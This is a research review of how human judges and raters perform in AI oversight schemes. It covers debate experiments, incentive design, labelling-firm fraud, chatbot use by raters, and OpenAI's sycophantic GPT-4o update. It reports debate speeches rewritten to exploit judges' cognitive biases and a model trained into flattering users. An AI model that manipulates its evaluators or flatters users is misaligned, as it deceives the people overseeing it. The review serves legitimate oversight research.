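They ran two experiments of their own. For the first, they recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), while chatting freely with GPT-3.5. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate.

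People who did not see the arguments got 69% right, significantly worse than the model's 75%. People who saw them got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

To get more committed judges for the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork. All had completed a small trial version and struck the researchers as prompt, committed and cooperative. Each judge worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, judges gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and gave new probabilities. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 75% were correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question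 online and gave final probabilities. Half the judges also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

The suggestions did not help. Judges who had them got 73% right and judges without them 74%, a difference well within chance. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

More troublingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, judges were on average more confident in its answer after looking things up than before, both with and without the suggestions. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so they had some sense of its errors. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One, who had accepted a wrong answer, wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

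Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits an existing belief. That is plausible, but the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones on which 20 minutes of searching would mislead anybody. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 judges in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Comparing a larger group like this with the judges, question by question, could show how much of the false confidence came from seeing GPT-4's answer first. Recchia and colleagues add that the effect may be weaker with expert judges or better methods, including debates of several turns.

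### Bias, belief and motive

These results give no evidence that the judges wanted GPT-4 to be right. If a judge searches for half an hour, finds two pages that agree with the AI and becomes more confident in a wrong answer, she is still accurately reporting what she believes.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of debates. They had language models argue about detective stories, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by repeating an early claim, adding logical fallacies, using jargon or making the speeches longer. Each of 369 judges from Prolific read one debate and named the culprit.

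The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, a side would win about 59% of the time when it used a trick and 41% when its opponent did. The researchers applied the tricks to both true and false accusations. No single trick had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the trick and moved none away from it, so the result applies to tricks already selected as promising.

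In 2025, Rahman and colleagues studied debates over controversial claims, which raise the separate problem of judges who start with strong beliefs. Such judges may be hard to persuade, but they aren't necessarily dishonest. A judge who is convinced that a safe medicine is dangerous, and says so, is reporting her judgement faithfully, and better arguments might change her mind. They wouldn't change the verdict of a colleague who knows the medicine is safe but calls it dangerous because he owns shares in a competitor.

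Recchia and colleagues describe a person who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. She may believe the model because it is usually right about other things, and also because her institution would like the answer to be yes. In practice, these two influences can be hard to tell apart. Recchia and colleagues call the first an implicit consultancy effect, in which knowing or guessing what the model would say affects her judgement before any oversight method is applied. In their main experiment, they reproduced this influence by telling judges that the AI was usually right. No experiment described here reproduced the influence of an institution's preferred answer.

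### Does paying for accuracy change the verdicts?

A few of these studies varied what judges could earn, which is the closest they come to testing motive. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the first wave of 67 judges received $17.50 for each question they completed, right or wrong, and up to $100 more for explaining their reasoning. The second wave of 39 judges received the same rate per question plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the 48 questions. Judges without the suggestions were 74% accurate in both waves, and judges in the second wave still became more confident in wrong answers after doing their research.

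The waves also differed in their instructions, and judges were not assigned to them at random, so we can't conclude that money makes no difference. The bonus was also a poor reward for checking. A judge who copied GPT-4 every time could expect about $506, while one who did the research and got 74% right could expect about $500. The researchers needed another way to make people do the work, so they asked judges to record their screens.

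Their first experiment did randomise an unusual bonus. They told half the participants that they could earn £6 on top of their £18.16 if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the model became ten percentage points more accurate on other questions. The offer had no significant effect on participants' answers. Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant's conversations raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, just short of the target. Participants could not tell whether taking more care would help them earn the bonus, so the null result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary pay for accuracy.

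The cleanest comparison comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind asked people on Prolific to check facts in AI-written sentences. Some could double their hourly pay by rating at least six sentences and getting 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, the bonus made no real difference to accuracy on the hardest sentences, which was 67.3% without it and 68.9% with it. Raters who could earn the bonus seemed to take longer, perhaps because they were trying harder at a task they could not do much better. They were more accurate on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, at 67% compared with 61% for raters without the bonus, though this difference only just reached statistical significance.

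With AI help, the bonus did not raise accuracy either, or stop people from following the AI's wrong verdicts when they could see its reasoning. The researchers ran these assisted groups a week after the others, so that comparison is less reliable. The 80% threshold may also have weakened the incentive. A rater who is right 68% of the time has about a 38% chance of reaching it if she stops after six sentences, but less than 10% if she rates 36.

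Liu and colleagues paid judges $4.50, plus 50 cents for naming the true culprit. A judge who raised her chance of being right from 50% to 70% by reading carefully would earn an extra 10 cents on average, so the bonus worked more as a signal of what the researchers wanted than as a financial incentive to provide it.

| Experiment | How the researchers secured effort | Extra pay for correct answers |
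|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Labelling company chose the workers; answer shown after each question | None |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Approval rating of at least 97%; excluded people averaging under two minutes a question | None directly; £6 for a strategy that improved an AI |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | Trial task and screen recordings | None in the first wave, $15 each in the second |
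| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Pool filtered for general competence; quiz on the instructions | None, or a doubled hourly rate for 80% accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | Approval rating of 100%; excluded people who failed a story check or read too fast | $0.50 |

Liu and colleagues removed 31 of their 400 judges for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. This is good practice for testing whether a trick works on people who read the debate, but it also excludes some of the least diligent judges from the results. A developer who buys labels in bulk may train a model on the answers of such judges.

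A more basic problem is that paying judges for matching a known answer gives them a reason to look for the truth and report it. The results then show only how judges behave when they have that reason. Developers cannot offer the same payment on the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for, because nobody knows the answers. This objection doesn't apply to Bowman and colleagues or to the first wave of the freelancer study, where pay did not depend on being right, but those judges also had nothing to gain from being wrong.

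### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would keep the known answers but stop paying every judge to match them. Suppose each debate concerns whether a program is ready to release, and half the programs contain a serious bug that the researchers know about. All judges get the same instruction, which is to report what they believe. The researchers then assign them at random to one of three kinds of pay:

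- $5 whatever the verdict
- $4, plus $1 if the verdict is correct
- $4, plus $1 if the verdict is "release", whether or not the program works

The main measure is how often judges approve programs with bugs. If judges paid for accuracy approve fewer of these programs than judges paid a flat rate, the flat-rate judges were not trying as hard as they could. If the third group, which has a stake in the outcome, approves more of them than the flat-rate group, that stake has distorted its verdicts.

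Within each group, half the judges should see a debate and half should see only the program. This would show whether debate restrains an interested judge or merely informs a willing one. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Bad programs approved | Flat pay | Paid for "release" |
|---|---|---|
| Without debate | 25% | 45% |
| With debate | 15% | 40% |

Here debate helps the willing judges, but the gap between the two groups grows from 20 points to 25. If the bottom right figure were 17% instead, debate would have been more valuable. That might happen if judges find it awkward to approve a program after somebody has pointed to the line that breaks it.

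Two additions would help distinguish dishonesty from self-deception. After the last verdict, the researchers could ask the judges, without telling them in advance, to predict what a panel of experts had said about the same programs, and pay them for correct predictions. A judge who approved a program but predicts that the experts rejected it was probably not reporting her own view. The researchers could also ask judges who reject a program to identify the bug. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) complain in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight studies mostly check whether a verdict is right and seldom whether the judge found the real problem. Their datasets already provide much of the material for such a check, including flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science and programming, many with expert notes on what is wrong.

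Distinguishing a 25% error rate from a 15% one takes about 250 verdicts per group, by the usual statistical standards. At $5 a judge, six groups of that size would cost around $7,500, and including programs without bugs would roughly double that. Finding out whether debate changes the gap would take two to three times as many judges. Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed trial debates to measure human error, and the institute could add the different kinds of pay to such trials with few other changes.

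Judges may take the third payment, an open offer of money for "release", as a hint about what the researchers want, and comply out of politeness. Tying the dollar to the launch of a fictional team's product would make the stake look more like an employee's. It would still be only a dollar, so if judges resisted it, that would be little evidence about people whose bonuses or careers depend on a verdict. But if judges on Prolific approved broken programs for a dollar, it would be hard to keep assuming that people with far more at stake would not.

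## How do paid raters and users behave when they give feedback?

Commercial AI systems are trained on feedback that paid raters and users give outside controlled experiments. Paid raters are often contractors of labelling firms, which sell their judgements to developers. Users rate replies in passing and are not paid. Evidence about both groups comes from surveys, existing datasets, developers' own accounts and journalists' interviews. It is patchier than the experimental evidence, but it includes people whom an experimenter would have screened out.

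### Pay and speed

Casper and colleagues observed that paying raters per example gives them an incentive to cut corners, and this incentive can be large. Suppose a firm pays $2 per comparison. A careful rater spends six minutes on each, earns $20 an hour and is wrong 10% of the time. A rater who skims spends two minutes on each, earns $60 an hour and is wrong 30% of the time. If the firm re-checks one comparison in twenty and refuses to pay for the mistakes it finds, the skimmer loses about 90 cents an hour and still earns nearly three times as much as the careful rater.

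The threat of dismissal is stronger. In this example the firm would catch the skimmer in a mistake about once every two hours, but it would also catch the careful rater about once every twenty hours. If it dismissed people for a single mistake, it would soon lose its best raters. It has to wait for a pattern, and it needs reviewers who can tell a mistake from a reasonable difference of opinion.

An hourly wage removes the reward for speed, but it lets people earn more by working slowly. Firms therefore set time limits, which restore much of the pressure to rush. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist who worked for a leading AI laboratory through an online talent broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. Under that rule, a rater who has ten minutes to judge a reply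 but needs fifteen to do it properly earns more by submitting a guess within the limit than by finishing the evaluation.

Taking too long on a task can also count as misconduct. Business Insider reported in *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay* that five contractors lost access to their accounts without warning. Handshake AI, a labelling start-up, cited contract violations that included task times above its benchmarks. The firm may have suspected people of padding their hours, but it's hard to tell from a timesheet whether someone was padding or working carefully.

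Some pay rules even reward a particular finding. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a friend's work for Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling firm Scale AI. The friend, a mathematics student, set problems for a model, marked the first wrong line in its reasoning and supplied a correction. If the model solved a problem quickly, the platform classed the problem as too easy and paid him nothing, even if he had spent an hour on it. Other mathematicians had to approve each problem and its answer, which limits abuse, and circe reports none. Still, a labeller who is unsure whether a step is wrong or merely clumsy earns money only if he calls it wrong.

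Raters might take more care if they expected good work to lead to more work, but many have little reason to expect that. When Google let about 200 AI contractors go, some heard that their project was winding down, while others thought they were dismissed for complaining about pay and conditions, according to Tom's Hardware. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics alongside time pressure and low wages. Raters who don't know how the firm measures quality can do little more than guess what the reviewers like.

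### Spam and fraud at labelling firms

The best-documented failure occurred in Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme meant to supply Google with specialists' judgements. According to internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024, obtained by *Inc.* and described by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a GPT model. They were often paid anyway. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an article on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, says Scale AI's expert programmes hired in bulk without proper vetting, and accuses the firm of deliberately giving workers unsuitable tasks to justify low pay.

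Vetting also fails if the person who passes it isn't the person who does the work. *AI training is booming* describes a trade in labelling accounts, with at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake ones. Facebook removed about 40 of the groups. Labelling firms forbid reselling accounts and try to block it. When they fail, a developer may believe that a doctor judged a medical reply when the doctor only passed the entrance test and someone else judged the reply.

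Gibberish is the least worrying kind of bad data because anyone who reads it can throw it out. A wrong choice between two plausible replies is much harder to spot, and these reports give no estimate of how common such choices were.

### Raters who use language models

Raters who want to save effort can also use a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues report that Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. Veselovsky and colleagues also found, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), that countermeasures such as disabling copy and paste reduce this use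 but don't eliminate it.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44% had seen language-model use in their data. This is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, which could be far from the share of workers who caused it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that some of the others had missed it.

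Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected some workers to use language models, and 31 of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. The other ten took none, and five of them did not know what to do. The abstract's statement that half were unsure what precautions to take could also mislead, because it refers only to these five people.

The 44 researchers identified the problem mostly from an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool. Twenty-five researchers excluded the affected answers, while six kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, but nobody had asked them not to.

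Developers of language models have the same trouble. In September, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reported that contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarises the findings. Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about this work said that firms had dismissed people for using AI, and one said that colleagues used it "all the time". Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, confirmed that it bans language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

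Reviewers who audit other contractors are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the guidelines describe as unreliable. They look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of dashes and unusually quick work. They must not disclose their reasons for suspecting AI use, because raters who know the signs can hide them. These checks can miss a rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and clicks on its choice, because she writes no text to inspect and can wait a few minutes before submitting so that her work doesn't look too quick.

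If the chatbot judges well, a label taken from it may be better than the rater's own, but the developer loses the independent human judgement it paid for. When many raters consult the same chatbot, they share its mistakes, so a majority vote among them is little more reliable than a single query to the chatbot.

According to IBTimes Australia's summary, another contractor, who had trained models for several firms, told Cox that they sometimes ignored the outputs and picked one at random, and at other times deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference. That is probably right for one rater among thousands, but deliberately picking the worst distorts the results more than picking at random. Suppose careful raters prefer reply A to reply B 80% of the time. If a tenth of raters choose at random, A's share falls to 77%. If that tenth always reverses the choice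 a careful rater would make, it falls to 74%, twice as large a drop.

Anonymous interviews cannot show how common either habit is, and dismissed or unhappy contractors have more reason than contented ones to speak to a journalist. But OpenAI's rules and Mercor's statement show that the companies buying and selling this work regard undisclosed AI use as a regular problem, even on projects that reportedly pay more than $50 an hour.

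### Ratings with no opinion behind them

A rater may do the work herself and try hard, but still have no opinion to report. Survey researchers call the resulting answers non-attitudes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no settled opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

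Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when raters judge AI output. They count a rating as a non-attitude if the rater has no real preference and responds only because the task demands it. A constructed preference, which a rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, carries some information but may change with the wording. A third kind of response comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a misunderstood task. They accept that many ratings do reflect genuine preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better.

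Their diagnosis relies on consistency. A rater with a real preference should give much the same answer when an item is repeated, reworded without changing its meaning, or shown with its options in a different order, and should take similar positions on related items. But a rater can pass all these tests while consistently judging the wrong thing, for example by taking "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer wants to know which reply is more informative.

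Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests to two public datasets. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

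The 57% is a share of cases already chosen for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM reflect no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also classify these cases largely by their content. They treat an unstable rating as a non-attitude when the material offers no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting, and as a constructed preference when the material raises real considerations. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but their definitions more or less guarantee that.

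In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a technical paraphrase of it.

These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the full set would therefore learn a different standard of harm from one trained without those raters' scores. Nobody has yet shown which standard produces the better model.

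They conclude that inconsistent raters lean towards permissiveness, but carelessness could produce the same pattern. Suppose attentive raters would score a dangerous prompt at 80. Someone who clicks at random on the scale averages 50 and is also inconsistent. If attentive raters would score most of the prompts well above 50, careless raters will appear more permissive even if they don't lean in any direction. A person who clicks 100 every time without reading would appear as strict as possible, and removing inconsistent raters would not remove her because her scores are perfectly consistent.

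Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't show whether a rater made too little effort or had no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. This is evidence against the explanation that a few raters never pay attention, but it does less to rule out raters whose attention comes and goes. A rater might read a question about reactors closely, skim one about etiquette and answer arbitrarily for "Hello", partly because she has no view and partly because forming one seems pointless.

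Raters who skim and raters who have no opinion need different remedies. A longer time limit or better pay might make a skimming rater more consistent. A rater with no opinion needs a way to say so, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people may answer "I don't know". To help tell the two problems apart, a developer could give raters the same items repeatedly, paying some raters more and offering others an "I don't know" option. If higher pay makes the ratings more consistent, lack of effort was at least part of the problem.

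### What a thumbs-up reports

Unlike raters, chatbot users have real questions of their own and no instructions for judging the answers. A thumbs-up usually means the user liked the reply. But the developer may be training the model to give accurate and useful advice, which people don't always like.

OpenAI ran into this difference in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and that the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

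An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can be candid or flattering:

| | Main signal | User signal | Total at 80% main, 20% user | Total at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Flattering reply | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Both signals score the replies exactly as before. Once the user signal gets more than three-eighths of the weight, training favours flattery.

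OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't blame user feedback alone. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. User feedback probably contributed, but we don't know by how much because no published experiment isolates the effect of the clicks.

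The checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

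Nothing in this account suggests that users lied or clicked carelessly. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up because she enjoyed it has reported her reaction correctly. The signal became inaccurate when OpenAI used it in training as a measure of quality. Rewarding users for honesty would not have helped, since they were already honest. OpenAI writes that it is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

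### Estimating how attentive anonymous users are

Other users may click at random to get back to their conversation. A developer can't easily test them with gold questions (tasks whose answers it already knows), because users choose what to ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless users without reading their conversations. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies so they can choose the better one. Normally both replies come from the same model. Cai and Li would instead use a stronger model for one and a weaker model for the other, then record how often each user picks the stronger model's reply.

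Let μ be the probability that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's reply, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full attention. Then

P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 45 of 50 comparisons. A user with η = 0.5 does so in about 35, and a user who picks at random does so in about 25. If the models are closer and μ is 0.6, a fully attentive user picks the stronger one in about 30 of 50, which a user picking at random could easily match by luck.

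A user's choices alone don't reveal both how attentive the user is (η) and how often an attentive user picks the stronger model (μ). A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly inattentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples to estimate μ. Their algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, uses that guess and each user's choices to estimate the user's η, revises the guess to fit the estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The developer then discards the least attentive users and trains on feedback from the rest.

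In their main tests, Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each and dropped the bottom 20%. They measured how often the trained model's replies beat those of the untrained version. Filtering raised this win rate in all four main settings, by between one and six percentage points. In one series of tests it depended on the gap between the two models that wrote the replies:

| μ | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, filtered | Win rate if attentiveness were known |
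|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

All the users were simulated. An attentive user picked whichever reply a reward model scored higher, and an inattentive one picked at random. The results show that the algorithm can find inattentive users when people behave exactly as its equation assumes. Cai and Li acknowledge that a real person's attention may vary, for example with the length of the replies.

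Real users also ask different questions, but Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A chemist might ask questions on which both models are equally poor, choose carefully every time and still pick each model about half the time. The algorithm would mark her as careless and delete her feedback, even though she knows the subject. Cai and Li suggest reducing this problem by grouping users by topic, which would require enough chemists to form a group.

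The method would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode either. Cai and Li define μ by what the whole population prefers, so a user in effect counts as attentive by agreeing with other people. If most people prefer flattery and the stronger model is better at it, users who reward flattery will look more attentive than those who resist it.

### The same label from different causes

Suppose one person picks the stronger model's reply in 25 of 50 comparisons. She may have tossed a coin each time, or read every reply closely without being able to tell which was better. She may also have judged half of them honestly and reversed her verdict on the rest because she wanted certain replies to lose. Her estimated attentiveness is about zero in each case. A developer with plenty of users can drop her without knowing which explanation is true, but would need to know if only twenty people in the world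 could judge the task.

Other records can narrow the possible explanations. Answers given within two seconds suggest carelessness, and reversals that all concern one company's products suggest a motive. But a patient saboteur can take as long as a diligent rater, and an honest specialist may disagree with everyone else on a single topic. Only an interview revealed the contractor who sometimes chose the worst output on purpose and sometimes chose at random.

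To separate the causes, a developer would have to change the conditions, for example by allowing more time or explaining the replies, and see whose answers change.

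## Why does AI assistance weaken the evaluator's reason to check?

Schemes such as debate and amplification give the evaluator AI help so that she can judge work that would otherwise be beyond her. But with this help, she also gains less by checking. If the assistant is nearly always right, an evaluator who copies its answers will be too, and the developer will struggle to tell her apart from one who checked every answer.

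### The human-AI contracting paradox

*The human-AI contracting paradox* (Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, 2025) examines organisations that have a person review an AI system whose failures are rare but expensive. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the reviewer must check output that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep her vigilant rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable. The organisation may then do best to delay adopting a better system, run it without a reviewer and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps its staff alert.

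Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already found, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that an employer who needs a person's effort may invest less in making the AI reliable. None of these options suits a developer that wants to supervise a very capable system, because the evaluator is there to catch the rare failures.

### What it costs to pay for accuracy

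Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turn the problem into a general model of a rater who reviews an AI assistant's suggestions. It has four ingredients:

- p, the probability that the suggestion is wrong
- e, the rater's effort, from 0 to 1, which the developer cannot see
- q(e), the probability that she corrects a suggestion that is wrong
- c(e), what the effort costs her

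A rater who makes no effort submits the suggestion as it stands. Her answer is wrong only if the assistant errs and she misses the error, so

P(correct answer) = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

The rater knows p and the payment rule, and chooses the effort that gives her the most after subtracting its cost. Payments can't be negative.

In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the developer pays a reward R for each correct answer. The rater's expected gain is

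R × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e²/2

Additional effort raises the evaluator's expected pay at the rate Rp and her costs at the rate e, so she stops at e = Rp. Her effort only makes a difference when the assistant is wrong, so the expected reward for it shrinks as p, the probability of an error, falls.

Suppose the developer wants the rater to put in an effort of 0.5, which catches half the assistant's errors. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the reward R for a correct answer has to be 5. The rater's answers are right 95% of the time, so the developer expects to pay 4.75 per task. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, R has to be 50 and the expected payment is 49.75. In both cases, a payment of only 0.125 would compensate the rater for her effort. Nearly all the money pays for answers that the assistant got right. The accuracy bonus in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment had the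 same weakness, since copying GPT-4 paid about as well as doing the research.

Yin and colleagues prove that the pattern holds well beyond the simple case. If pay rises in proportion to correct answers, and the rater values each extra dollar equally, then sustaining a given effort requires

expected pay ≥ C / p

where C is a constant that depends on the effort wanted. This covers schemes that pay only for answers that pass a random spot check. It also covers gold questions, because the assistant gets most of those right too and a rater who copies it usually passes.

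They then allow any rule based on the rater's record of right and wrong answers, such as a bonus for reaching 95% accuracy or for agreeing with other raters. The minimum now grows more slowly:

expected pay ≥ μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

Here μ(w) is the value the rater places on a payment of w, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. If she values each dollar equally, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% doubles this minimum instead of multiplying it by ten. The minimum still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse.

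The general result applies only when a single payment rule must sustain effort at every error rate. A developer who knows that p is 0.01 can write a rule for that rate. Suppose the rule pays the rater about 82 if she gets all 100 answers in a batch right, and nothing otherwise. One missed error now loses her the whole bonus, and her best choice is again an effort of 0.5. She gets every answer right about 61% of the time, so the developer expects to pay 49.75 for all 100 tasks. With a reward per answer, a single task would cost that much.

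But to get this saving, the developer has to know the right answer to all 100 tasks. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the developer must check batches of 1,000 to keep the cost per task the same.

Fines would also work in theory. With a fine of 50 for each wrong answer, the rater would choose an effort of 0.5 and expect to lose only 0.25 per task. But at a wage of 0.50 per task, one overlooked error would cancel her pay for a hundred tasks, and few people would take that job. The assumption that payments can't be negative is therefore realistic.

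An AI assistant can weaken an evaluator's incentive to check carefully if it saves more effort on careless work than on careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who chooses between high effort, which always produces good output, and low effort, which produces it only some of the time. Suppose careful work costs her 10, careless work costs her 6, and careless work passes 80% of the time. If the employer pays only for good output, being careful costs her 4 more and raises her chance of being paid by 20 percentage points, so the wage must be at least 4 / 0.2 = 20 to make careful work worthwhile. If an AI tool cuts the cost of careful work to 9 and of careless work to 3, the difference grows to 6 and the minimum wage rises to 6 / 0.2 = 30.

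Fahn and colleagues assume, based on recent studies of writing and customer support, that AI helps most with reaching an acceptable standard. If the tool also raises the pass rate of careless work to 90%, the necessary wage doubles again to 60. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, call this last increase the free-riding effect. In Fahn and colleagues' model, employers may respond by offering lower-paid jobs that require less effort.

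### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to pay the rater for catching errors the developer has planted. In a small, randomly chosen fraction ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the assistant shows a suggestion that the developer knows is wrong. The rater earns a bonus b for each sentinel task she answers correctly. She doesn't know which tasks are sentinels, so she has to treat every task as a possible one.

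With the same effort and cost functions as before, her expected gain from the bonus is ρ × b × e − e²/2, so she chooses e = ρb, which doesn't depend on the assistant's error rate. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the developer expects to pay 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task.

The table compares the two schemes at an effort of 0.5. It leaves out base pay and the cost of making sentinels.

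| AI error rate | Accuracy pay per task | Sentinel bonus per task | Accuracy pay per real error caught | Sentinel bonus per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75 | 0.25 | 95 | 5.30 |
| 1% | 49.75 | 0.25 | 9,950 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 499.75 | 0.25 | 999,500 | 526 |

The last column still grows as the assistant improves. For a fixed price, sentinels keep the rater checking, but she finds fewer and fewer errors, and at some point the developer may decide that the remaining errors aren't worth paying to find.

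Using more sentinels raises effort but leaves fewer ordinary tasks to learn from. Yin and colleagues calculate the best share of sentinels for a developer who wants to estimate an average from the labels. It is about 9% when base pay is 1 per task, the bonus is 10 and sentinels cost almost nothing to make.

Taken literally, the scheme lets a rater get every sentinel right without reading anything if labels can only be yes or no, because she can simply reverse every suggestion. She earns an expected 0.50 per task, twice the careful rater's bonus, and mislabels every ordinary task where the suggestion was correct. The model excludes this strategy because Yin and colleagues assume that a rater either corrects a mistake or leaves the suggestion alone.

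A developer could close the loophole by adding tasks on which it knows the suggestion is right, and paying for those too. Suppose these make up another 5% of tasks, also with a bonus of 10. Accepting every suggestion and reversing every suggestion now both earn 0.50 per task, while a rater with an effort of 0.5 earns 0.75, or 0.625 after the cost of her effort. The developer pays three times as much, but the amount still doesn't depend on how good the assistant is.

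### Can raters spot the sentinels?

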